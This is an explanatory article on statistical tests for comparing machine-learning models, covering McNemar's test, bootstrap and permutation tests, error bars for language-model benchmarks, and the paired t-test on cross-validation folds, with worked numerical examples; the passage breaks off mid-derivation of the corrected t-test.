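# Statistical tests for comparing machine-learning models on cross-validation folds and held-out data

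## What it means to say that one model beats another

Statistical tests for comparing machine-learning models help judge whether a gap between two measured scores reflects a real difference in quality or only chance variation in a limited sample. Researchers use them to compare a new method with an older one, and engineers use them to choose which model to put into a product. The tests come from classical statistics, but machine learning adds a complication, because a model depends on its training data and repeating the work with fresh data would produce a different model.

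A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an image of a blood cell, and returns a prediction, such as the type of cell. A learning algorithm builds that function from training data, which are examples that people have already labeled with the right answers. Most algorithms also have hyperparameters, settings that someone must fix before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. To choose among settings, developers train a model with each one and score the models on development data (also called dev or validation data). The highest score tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck, so careful developers also keep held-out data, which they use only for the final comparison. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives two thirds for training and one third for testing as the typical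 split, and insists on using the test portion only once.

When data are scarce, analysts usually use K-fold cross-validation to avoid giving up a third of them for testing. The analyst divides the data into K equal parts, called folds, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. With 1,000 examples and K = 10, this produces ten models, each trained on 900 examples and tested on the other 100. Any two of the ten training sets share 800 examples, so the ten results are not independent, which causes many of the problems discussed in later sections.

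### Two classifiers and 200 blood cells

Suppose we want to know whether classifier A is better than classifier B, and we have both label the same 200 held-out blood cells. A is right on 170 of them (85%) and B on 160 (80%). Both are right on 150 cells and both are wrong on 20. Only one is right on the remaining 30 cells, A on 20 of them and B on 10.

The null hypothesis is that A and B are equally accurate over all the cells the classifiers could ever meet. If so, each of the 30 disputed cells is like the toss of a fair coin, and 30 tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 10, in either direction, about 10% of the time. This probability is the p-value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis and everything else behind the test, including that nobody chose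 to report this comparison because it looked good. A small p-value can therefore mean that some other assumption failed.

A p-value of 0.10 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this misreading common, even among people with a lot of statistical training.

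By convention, analysts report a difference when the p-value is 5% or below, a cut-off they should fix before seeing the data. If they keep to that rule and the test's assumptions hold, they will report a difference in at most about 5% of the comparisons where none exists. This share is the false-positive rate, or Type I error rate. The p-value for A's lead over B is above 5%, but that doesn't show that A and B are equal, because the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. A test's power is how often it reports a difference that does exist. If the 200 cells mirrored the whole population exactly, so that A really was five points better, a test on 200 cells would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. A test on 800 cells would detect it more than 90% of the time.

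An analyst can also estimate how large the gap is. A's five-point lead has a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. Going about two standard errors to either side of the lead gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 10.3 points. In the long run, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. This one just includes zero, but it also includes a lead of ten points, which the p-value alone would not show.

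### Fixed models and learning procedures

The blood-cell comparison concerned two trained classifiers, but researchers often want to compare the learning algorithms that produced them. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated this distinction with two examples before evaluating five statistical tests by simulation.

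In the first example, a company wants to sell an instrument that classifies blood cells. It collects a large number of cells, has a human expert label them, trains a classifier on them and builds that same classifier into every instrument it sells. The company needs to know how accurate this fixed classifier is. It doesn't need to know whether the learning algorithm would have done well if trained on a different collection of cells.

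The second example is an e-mail program that filters junk. Users flag the messages they consider junk, and from time to time a learning algorithm inside the program updates the filter from the accumulated examples. The company that makes the program must choose the algorithm before its customers' filters exist, and no two customers will have quite the same filter. It therefore needs the better learning procedure, meaning the whole process that turns a training set into a model, including any tuning.

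One trained model can beat another even when the procedure that produced it is worse on average. Suppose procedure A produces a filter with 97% accuracy from half of all mailboxes and one with 87% accuracy from the rest, while procedure B always produces one with 94%. If a company tries both on a single mailbox from the first half, A's filter wins by three points, and a million held-out messages would confirm that win beyond reasonable doubt. A would still be the wrong procedure to ship, because its filters average 92%.

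In symbols, write $f(x)$ for the right answer on example $x$, and $\hat f_A$ and $\hat f_B$ for the models that the two procedures produce from a training set $R$. For two fixed models the null hypothesis is

$$\Pr_{x}[\hat f_A(x) \neq f(x)] = \Pr_{x}[\hat f_B(x) \neq f(x)],$$

where only the test example $x$ is random. For two learning procedures it is

$$\Pr_{R,x}[\hat f_A(x) \neq f(x)] = \Pr_{R,x}[\hat f_B(x) \neq f(x)],$$

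where the training set $R$, of some given size, is random as well. That extra subscript is the whole difference, and it is surprisingly expensive.

Dietterich combined this distinction with two others: whether the analyst wants to estimate one accuracy or choose between two candidates, and whether there are enough data to set some aside for testing. Together, the three distinctions give eight questions about a single application, and a ninth question concerns several applications at once.

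| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this fixed model? | 1 | 2 |
| Which of two fixed models is more accurate? | 3 | 4 |
| How accurate are the models that a learning procedure produces? | 5 | 6 |
| Which of two learning procedures produces more accurate models? | 7 | 8 |
| Which of two learning procedures does better on new kinds of task? | 9 | 9 |

Questions 1 and 3 are easy because a separate test set answers them directly. Questions 2 and 4 can't be answered directly, since no separate data exist for testing the finished models. The usual workaround is to answer questions 6 and 8 instead, by finding which procedure usually gives the better model from data sets of about this size, and then to use the model it gave this time. For questions 5 and 7, one can split a large data set into several separate training sets and a common test set, and see how the results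 vary across training sets. Dietterich considered question 9 perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in the field, and left it for future research.

Anyone who invents a learning algorithm needs answers to questions 7, 8 and 9. Many research data sets are too small for question 7, so Dietterich concentrated on question 8, and most later work on cross-validation tests has done the same. Question 8 has no exact answer because every method for it must train on somewhat less than the full data set. The analyst must therefore assume that the difference in performance between the two procedures changes only slowly with the amount of training data.

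In practice people slide from one kind of question to the other without noticing. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the example of a paper that declares logistic regression good at some problem and backs this up by testing one fitted model on held-out data. They also worked out how much harder the question about procedures is. Let $n$ be the size of training set that matters and $N$ the total number of examples available. Consider any test that treats the two procedures as black boxes, to run as often as one wishes but not to analyse, and that keeps its false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$ for every possible pair of procedures and every possible source of data. When $N$ is large, the power of such a test cannot exceed about

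$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average gap between the procedures and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap that any two models could show on the task. If $N$ is about equal to $n$ and $\alpha$ is 5%, the ceiling is 10% even for the largest gap possible. For a five-point gap on a task where $\Delta_{\max}$ is 1, the ceiling doesn't reach 80% until $N$ is some 57 times $n$. Hardly anybody has that much data to spare.

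Cross-validation tests can still be useful, but they avoid this limit on power by assuming something about the data or the procedures, and their false-positive rates are only as trustworthy as those assumptions. Luo and Barber examined one such assumption, stability, which means that removing a single training example barely changes a model's loss. They found that the limit remains unless stability is so strong that models trained on different training sets all perform almost alike. In that case, questions about a fitted model and questions about the procedure that trained it have the same answer.

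### Where the luck comes from

Dietterich listed four sources of random variation that a test of learning procedures must account for. The first is the choice of test data. A may score higher than B on one sample of cells even though the two classifiers are equally good over the whole population, and this happens more often with smaller samples.

Another source of variation is the choice of training data. Some algorithms, especially decision trees, are unstable, meaning that adding or deleting a few training examples can change the resulting model a great deal. Training itself can also be random. A neural network typically starts from random weights, and training it again on the same data from different starting weights will usually produce a different network.

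The last of the four is wrong labels. If a fixed fraction of the test examples carry random wrong labels, no algorithm can get its error rate below that fraction. Wrong labels also shrink the gap between models. In a two-class problem, flipping 5% of the test labels at random reduces a true five-point lead to an expected 4.5 points.

Hyperparameter tuning is a fifth source of variation. Two developers who tune on the same data will often settle on different values, because they tried different candidates or split the development data differently. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this effect on five tasks covering images, text and the binding of peptides to immune proteins. They ran each of three common search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search, and held all other randomness fixed. On average,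 the search caused about as much variance as the random starting weights. Resampling the data caused the most, generally more than twice as much as the starting weights. Rerunning a network with a few new random seeds, a common way to estimate its uncertainty, can therefore miss much of the variance.

Hyperparameter tuning should be listed separately from randomness inside training because a full search can take hundreds of training runs, so people rarely repeat it, and because picking the best of many candidates adds selection bias to the variance. The two could also be grouped together. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) treats tuning as part of the learning procedure, provided that everything the search uses comes from the training portion.

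How much of this can a single train-test split reveal? Eve and colleagues divide the variance of a measured score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{score}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{Var}[\text{score} \mid g]\big]}_{\text{evaluation noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_g\big[\text{true performance of } g\big]}_{\text{training instability}}$$

Here $g$ is the trained model. Evaluation noise is the variation due to which examples happen to be in the test set. One split is enough to estimate it, because a test set holds many examples and the analyst can see how the results vary across them. The 2.7-point standard error in the blood-cell example came from that variation across examples. It already includes the noise from random wrong labels, though the analyst can't tell from the split whether a given error is the model's or the labeller's.

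A single split yields one trained model per procedure, so we can't estimate from it how much a procedure's results vary between training runs, however large the test set is. Measuring the effect of random seeds requires training again with new seeds, measuring the effect of tuning requires running the search again, and measuring the effect of the training data requires new training sets. Dietterich therefore advised against using a single split to compare procedures unless there is reason to think these effects are small. Nadeau and Bengio later complained that most significance tests in the machine-learning literature left out the variability due to the choice of training set.

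None of this matters to a company with two finished blood-cell classifiers, because the models won't change. Bouthillier and colleagues make the same point about models rented through an online service or entered in a competition, for which the test data are the only source of variation left.

### Scoring both models on the same examples

There is one cheap improvement that applies almost everywhere, which is to test both models on the same examples and analyse the differences. Statisticians call this a paired test. It works because some examples are hard for every model and others easy for every model, so part of the luck of the draw hits both scores alike and cancels when one subtracts them:

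$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two measured accuracies. In the blood-cell example the variances for a single cell are 0.1275 for A and 0.16 for B, and the covariance is 0.07. If A and B had each labelled a different set of 200 cells, the covariance would drop out and the standard error of the gap would be 3.8 points. On the same 200 cells it is 2.7. Matching that without pairing would take about 390 cells for each classifier, nearly twice as many, and in medicine somebody has to pay an expert to label each one. The gain depends on the overlap in the models' mistakes, and it vanishes if they err on unrelated examples.

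Analysts can lose this benefit by accident. Dietterich describes a popular test that treats the two error rates as independent even when both come from the same test set, and he admits to having used it himself.

Training runs can also be paired. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving both procedures the same data splits and, where it makes sense, the same random seeds, so that a favorable training set helps both. In cross-validation, each fold then gives one fold difference, the performance of A minus that of B on the same test fold.

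Four approaches to the comparison are in use, and they suit different questions. A test on one held-out set is for finding out which of two fixed models is more accurate on new examples, which is all the maker of the blood-cell instrument needs to know. A test across cross-validation folds suits someone like the junk-mail company, with a limited data set and two procedures to choose between. Confidence intervals from all the cross-validated errors describe the average gap between the models that one particular cross-validation produced, and they apply to the gap between the procedures only under further assumptions. Repeating the whole experiment, with new splits, new seeds and ideally new tuning each time, takes the most computation, but it is the way to learn how large a procedure's advantage is and how often it would appear if someone else ran everything again.

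## Testing two fixed models on one held-out set

When the maker of the blood-cell instrument compares its two trained classifiers, each one is a fixed function, so if the company draws the held-out cells independently, the result on one cell doesn't affect the result on another. The 200 pairs of results are then independent draws from one population, as ordinary paired tests assume. The company doesn't need to know how the learning algorithms work or how stable they are, and the limit on power that Luo and Barber derived for learning procedures doesn't apply. The test also takes little compute, because each algorithm has to run only once.

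These tests assume that nobody has used the held-out data to make a choice. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, describes forecasting software that picks a model by cross-validation inside the training period and then compares it once with a naive forecast on the test set. The test observations had no part in the selection, so the comparison is a valid test of a single hypothesis fixed in advance. In Gogas's simulations on random walks, whose changes nobody can predict, reporting whichever of ten models did best on the test set produced a false success in 32% of data sets, compared with 0 to 1% for the software's protocol. Reusing the same test set over months of development causes a similar problem more gradually.

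### McNemar's test

The usual paired test for accuracy is the one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose two models label the same 1,000 held-out examples:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 870 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 50 | 50 |

A is 90% accurate and B is 92% accurate. Both models are right on 870 examples and both are wrong on 50, so those 920 examples can't help us choose between them. The comparison depends on the other 80 examples, which exactly one model gets wrong. Only A is wrong on $n_A = 50$ of them, and only B is wrong on $n_B = 30$.

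If the two models are equally accurate over the whole population, each disputed example is a fair coin toss. The count $n_A$ then follows a binomial distribution with mean $(n_A+n_B)/2$ and variance $(n_A+n_B)/4$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$z = \frac{n_A - \tfrac12(n_A+n_B)}{\tfrac12\sqrt{n_A+n_B}} = \frac{n_A-n_B}{\sqrt{n_A+n_B}},$$

which is approximately a standard normal variable, so its square approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. One refinement remains. Moving a single disputed example from one side to the other changes $n_A-n_B$ by two, so the difference can only take every second value, while the chi-squared curve is smooth. The usual correction treats a difference of 20 as covering everything from 19 to 21 and therefore subtracts 1:

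$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_A-n_B|-1)^2}{n_A+n_B} = \frac{(20-1)^2}{80} = 4.51.$$

A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.03. An exact calculation with 80 coin tosses gives 0.033, so the approximation is good here. The exact calculation, also used for the 20-to-10 split of blood cells, is safer when there are few disputed examples. With only five, no result can reach the 5% level, because even a 5-to-0 split in either direction occurs in 2 of the 32 possible sequences of tosses, or about 6% of the time.

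Now suppose an analyst has only the two accuracies, 90% and 92%, and treats them as if they came from separate test sets. The average error rate is 9%, so

$$z = \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{2\times 0.09\times 0.91/1000}} = 1.56,$$

and the p-value is about 0.12. The same data that gave a significant result now don't.

The unpaired formula assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated. If they were, both models would be wrong on about 8 examples (8% of A's 100 errors) instead of 50, and they would disagree on 164 examples instead of 80. The numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 13 in 164 coin tosses and by about 9 in 80. B's lead of 20 examples is therefore 1.6 times the typical gap without pairing and 2.2 times with it. The standard error of the two-point lead is 1.3 percentage points without pairing, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 4.5, and 0.9 with pairing, which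 gives an interval of about 0.3 to 3.7.

The accuracies alone don't determine whether the difference is significant. If B had been right on every example that A got right and on 20 more, the accuracies would still be 90% and 92%, but McNemar's statistic would be 18 and the p-value about 0.00002. Readers therefore can't run McNemar's test when a paper reports only accuracies. The unpaired test can also produce too many false positives when two models fail on different kinds of examples. Dietterich simulated pairs of equally accurate algorithms, each better than the other on its own half of the population, and found that the test's false-positive rate was unacceptable in some cases. Replacing the unpaired standard error with $\sqrt{n_A+n_B}/n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples, removes the problem. With the same correction for discreteness, the resulting $z$ is the square root of McNemar's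 statistic.

### Metrics other than accuracy

McNemar's test requires each prediction to be marked right or wrong, but many metrics don't score examples individually. The F1 score, for instance, combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the model flags), and is defined only for a whole test set. Analysts instead use two methods that work for almost any metric.

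The paired bootstrap treats the held-out set as a stand-in for the population. From the 1,000 examples, the analyst draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps both models' outputs for each example drawn, computes both F1 scores on this new set, and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. The method is paired because both models are scored on the same draw, so a draw with many hard examples lowers both scores.

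A permutation test (or randomization test) has the null hypothesis that the two models are interchangeable, so that swapping their outputs on any example makes no systematic difference. The analyst swaps the two outputs on each example with probability one half, recomputes the gap between the scores, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the observed one. For accuracy, swaps matter only on examples that exactly one model gets right, so the result matches the exact form of McNemar's test. Two models can have equal F1 scores without being interchangeable, for example when one has better precision and the other better recall. A small p-value for F1 is therefore evidence that the models behave differently, and the bootstrap interval is the better guide to how far apart their F1 scores are.

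Neither method works well on very small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that bootstrap intervals for the F1 score contained the true value less often than they should. Resampling a small test set can't produce kinds of example that the set doesn't contain.

### How many examples a one-point difference takes

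Before collecting test data, one can work out how large a difference they will be able to reveal. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in accuracy and $d$ the share of examples on which exactly one model is wrong. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of test examples needed is about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. With $d$ at 8%, as in the worked example, detecting a true one-point difference takes about 6,300 examples. If $d$ were only 2%, as it might be for two versions of the same network, about 1,600 would be enough, and at 20% it would take about 15,700. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. The analyst can estimate $d$ from development data.

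With 1,000 examples and $d$ at 8%, the smallest difference the test detects 80% of the time is 2.5 points. If B's true lead were exactly the two points measured, only about 60% of new test sets of the same size would give a significant result.

Test sets in medical imaging research often fall far short of these sizes. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a highly selective conference on medical image computing, with two researchers reading each paper independently. Of these, 126 covered classification and 221 covered segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour. More than 80% of the papers presented their best result in bold as evidence of superiority, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. Among papers with a test set, the median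 size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. The median lead of the top method over the runner-up was 0.01 in accuracy, equivalent to five more correct images out of 500, and 0.01 in the Dice coefficient, which measures how well a model's outline overlaps with an expert's.

They then estimated, for each paper with enough information, the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. For classification, their method starts from a flat prior, which means that before using the data it treats all combinations of values in the four cells of a table like the one above as equally likely. For our 50 and 30 disputed examples, their formula gives a probability of about 1.3%. The probability can't exceed 50%, because the winner scored higher.

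The calculation requires the share of images that both methods got right, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore ran five network architectures on 12 other imaging tasks and used the median share, 67%. For segmentation, they used the typical correlation between methods from a public competition data set. Forty-three classification papers and 131 segmentation papers qualified. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively.

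These figures count papers whose evidence left a sizeable chance of error, so they don't mean that 86% of the claims were false. They rely on a borrowed estimate of how much the methods' successes overlapped, but the conclusion held when Christodoulou and colleagues replaced the median overlap with its upper or lower quartile. Their calculation accounts only for chance in which images were in the test set. The risk of a false claim would be higher than the formula indicates if a team had tried several models on the test set or had a lucky training run.

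They also calculated that a measured lead of 0.01 in accuracy would need a test set at least eight times the median, or about 4,000 images, to bring the probability of a false claim below 5%. By the formula for $n$, an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.01 takes roughly three times as many images, because the measured lead will be smaller than the true one in half of all test sets.

### Error bars for language-model evaluations

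Few organisations could afford to train a large language model several times to see how much the result varies, and customers who rent a model online can't retrain it at all. Often they can only compare models with a paired test on one set of questions. In Dietterich's experiments, McNemar's was the only one of five tests with an acceptable false-positive rate for algorithms that can be run only once. Its conclusions apply to the finished models, but not to the methods that trained them.

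The held-out set here is usually a benchmark, a published list of questions with known answers. It counts as held out only if the questions did not leak into the training text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to the statistics of such evaluations, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population of similar ones. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score and comparing two models by their differences on each question.

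Language models add another kind of variation, because many of them choose words at random and may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance of a model's score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the benchmark. When there is no randomness in the answers and the two models' scores are moderately correlated across questions, Miller's version of the sample-size formula calls for 969 questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% power, and about 8,700 to detect a one-point difference.

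#### Questions that come in groups

A more serious problem is that benchmark questions are often not independent. A reading test may ask twenty questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. For each passage, the analyst subtracts the overall average difference between the two models from their difference on each question and adds up the results. The analyst then squares each passage's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the total number of questions. When the differences within a passage tend to fall on the same side of the average, the passage's sum is large and the standard error grows.

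Miller measured the effect of clustering on the scores of real models. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which presents 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. Because the ratio varies this much, an analyst can't know the size of the correction without calculating it.

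The same problem affects anyone who saves money by testing on a subset. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems in which each template generates many variants, and drew 100 problems at a time in different ways. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this. Taking $m$ questions from each source multiplies the variance by

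$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results on two questions from the same source. Here $\rho$ was 0.74, so with $m=10$ the standard deviation should grow about 2.8 times. It actually grew 3.5 times, mostly because the sample of 100 templates had used up a large part of all the templates available, which made its scores unusually steady.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval computed from the ten-template sample contained the right answer only 51% of the time. Bootstrapping whole templates instead of single problems raised this to 85%, which is still too low because there are only ten templates to resample. Qiu also drew 40 tasks from a single project in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs from 12 Python projects. The bootstrap intervals for these samples never contained the right answer, because a sample from one project contains no information about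 how projects differ.

Qiu estimates $\rho$ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and widens the interval by the square root of the formula. On samples concentrated in few sources, the widened intervals contained the right answer between 93% and 98% of the time. Qiu tested this on individual models' scores. For a comparison of two models, the relevant $\rho$ is the correlation between their differences, which may be smaller because pairing already cancels some of each template's difficulty.

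Permutation tests also need to keep related questions together. *MuSeToM* (2026) compared people and language models on 2,415 questions about what characters in a story believe, drawn from only 221 stories. It resampled whole stories 10,000 times to get confidence intervals. For the significance test, it shuffled the human and model results 99,999 times, swapping them for all of a story's questions at once. It computed the p-value as $(b+1)/100{,}000$, where $b$ is the number of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. The added 1 counts the real arrangement, so the p-value can never be zero.

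#### Small benchmarks and many models

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which an average over many independent questions is close to normally distributed. Many demanding benchmarks have too few questions for this approximation to be reliable. If a model answers all 20 questions of a test correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives 84% to 100%.

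In 80,000 simulated evaluations, Bowyer and colleagues found that 95% intervals from the usual normal-approximation formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson intervals for single scores and Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons and grouped questions. Their simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same flat distribution that those methods assume. But in further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. The exact form of McNemar's test gives a p-value for paired accuracies without using the normal approximation.

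*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, asks evaluators to state whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed list of questions, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the estimate depends on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. NIST analyzed results for 22 language models on three benchmarks and concluded that mixed-effects models, which estimate each question's difficulty alongside each language model's ability, can measure generalized accuracy with less uncertainty than simple averages. A separate NIST draft on benchmark practices, published for comment in early 2026, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

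Mixed-effects models also suit comparisons of many models at once, but a simple version assumes equally strong correlation within every group of questions, which Miller's formula doesn't (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026). Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant.

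### Training luck and the choice of split

The main weakness of McNemar's test for comparing learning algorithms is that it relies on a single training set. It can't show whether algorithm A would have outperformed algorithm B if both had trained on slightly different data.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, showed how this can affect a whole line of research. They studied programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. For almost two decades, researchers had ranked these programs on the same *Wall Street Journal* articles, split into the same training and test sections. Gorman and Bedrick chose nine programs published between 2000 and 2018, all with reported record results, and got six of them to run. On the standard split, the six ranked in the published order, and every difference between them was significant under McNemar's test.

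Gorman and Bedrick then retrained the programs on 20 random splits of the same articles and corrected the significance tests for running 20 of them. The Stanford tagger had beaten another program, LAPOS, by 0.13 points on the standard split. It was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits and worse on two. On a version of the data relabelled by a single expert, it was significantly better on none and worse on 14. They concluded that the Stanford tagger's advantage came from fitting the standard split too closely.

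The correction makes each test much stricter, so the tests could miss a small real advantage on some splits, but that can't explain 14 reversals. Most of the ranking held up, and three of the five comparisons between neighboring programs were significant on at least 19 of the 20 splits in both versions of the data. The tests on the standard split probably also overstated significance, because they treated about 130,000 words as independent although the words came from fewer than 5,500 sentences.

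Random splits can also mislead, because they make the test data resemble the training data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied to Gorman and Bedrick that random splits, like standard ones, make models look better than they will be in use. They suggested adding deliberately uneven splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Averages over many tasks can mislead too. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) compared leading models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average had a negligible lead relative to the variation between tasks, won on too few tasks, or would have lost its lead if a few tasks had been removed.

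Dietterich's second criticism is that the algorithms can't learn from examples held out for testing. Suppose a laboratory has only 300 labeled blood cells and holds out 100. The classifiers must learn from the other 200, and if they disagree as often as the two in the earlier blood-cell example, the test will reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

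## Testing the differences across cross-validation folds

With ten-fold cross-validation, the laboratory with only 300 labeled blood cells can test procedures A and B on all of them. Each fold holds 30 cells, and the fold difference is the number A labels correctly minus the number B labels correctly. Suppose the ten fold differences are 2, 0, 3, −1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2 and 1. A then labels 12 more of the 300 cells correctly than B, so its accuracy is four percentage points higher.

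The ordinary paired t-test compares the average fold difference with the distance by which such an average typically misses the true value. Write $\bar d$ for the mean of the $K$ fold differences and $S$ for their standard deviation. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{S/\sqrt{K}}.$$

In the example, $\bar d$ is 1.2 cells and $S$ is 1.32 cells, so the standard error is 0.42 cells and $t$ is 2.88. If the ten differences were independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, $t$ would follow Student's t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom and fall outside ±2.26 only 5% of the time. The p-value is about 0.02, so the laboratory would conclude that A is better.

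People like this test because it is easy to run. Cross-validation software already prints the fold scores, and the arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet. The procedure also tests every cell once, trains each model on 90% of the data, and works with any metric that can be computed on a fold, including F1. Of the tests whose power Dietterich measured, this one detected real differences most often, but it also detects differences that don't exist too often.

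### How shared data inflate the t statistic

Any two of the ten training sets share 240 of their 270 cells. If those cells happen to suit A, then A will do well in several folds at once, so ten good results are weaker evidence for A than they appear to be.

Dietterich uses a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each new case like the most similar training case, to show how the results of two-fold cross-validation can be correlated. Suppose the data contain a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another. If the whole small cluster lands in one half, the classifier does poorly on both folds. When trained without the small cluster, it gets every member of that cluster wrong, and when trained with it, it may match cases from the large cluster to the wrong neighbors. If the split divides the small cluster evenly, the classifier does well on both folds.

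To see what this does to the test, take $J$ fold differences, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the between-fold correlation, meaning the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their mean combines $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

The analyst doesn't know $\sigma^2$ or $\rho$ and has to estimate this quantity from the scatter of the differences. The sample variance $S^2$ equals the average, over all pairs of folds, of half the squared gap between the two differences. Each of those terms has expected value $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so

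$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Whatever the folds have in common cancels when we subtract one from another. If a lucky sample lifts all ten differences by two cells, $S$ doesn't change at all, although $\bar d$ is now two cells too high. The ordinary test divides $S^2$ by $J$ and so misses the $\sigma^2\rho$ term entirely. The true variance of the mean exceeds its estimate by the factor

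$$1 + \frac{J\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

This grows with $J$. More folds or more repetitions shrink the estimated standard error toward zero, but the true one never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and normally distributed differences, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate behaves as follows:

| Fold differences | True standard error of the mean | Standard error the test typically uses | False-positive rate |
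|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44σ | 0.30σ | 15% |
| 50 | 0.34σ | 0.13σ | 44% |
| 100 | 0.33σ | 0.09σ | 57% |
| 300 | 0.32σ | 0.05σ | 74% |

The last row corresponds to thirty repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. An analyst who does all that extra work ends up with a test that is wrong about three times in four when the two procedures are equally good. (The table gives every pair of differences the same correlation. In real repeated cross-validation, two folds from the same repetition and two folds from different repetitions will usually have somewhat different correlations.)

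The ordinary test measures variation due to the choice of split. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999) shows that, for repeated random splits, $S^2$ is an unbiased estimate of the variance of a fold difference when the data set is fixed and only the split changes. The ordinary test is therefore a reasonable way to ask whether A would still be ahead on average over every possible split of these 300 cells. That is rarely the question of interest, and the laboratory wants to know instead whether A would be ahead on another 300 cells.

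### The corrected t-test

The two formulas for the variance also show how to repair the test. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\mathbb{E}[S^2],$$

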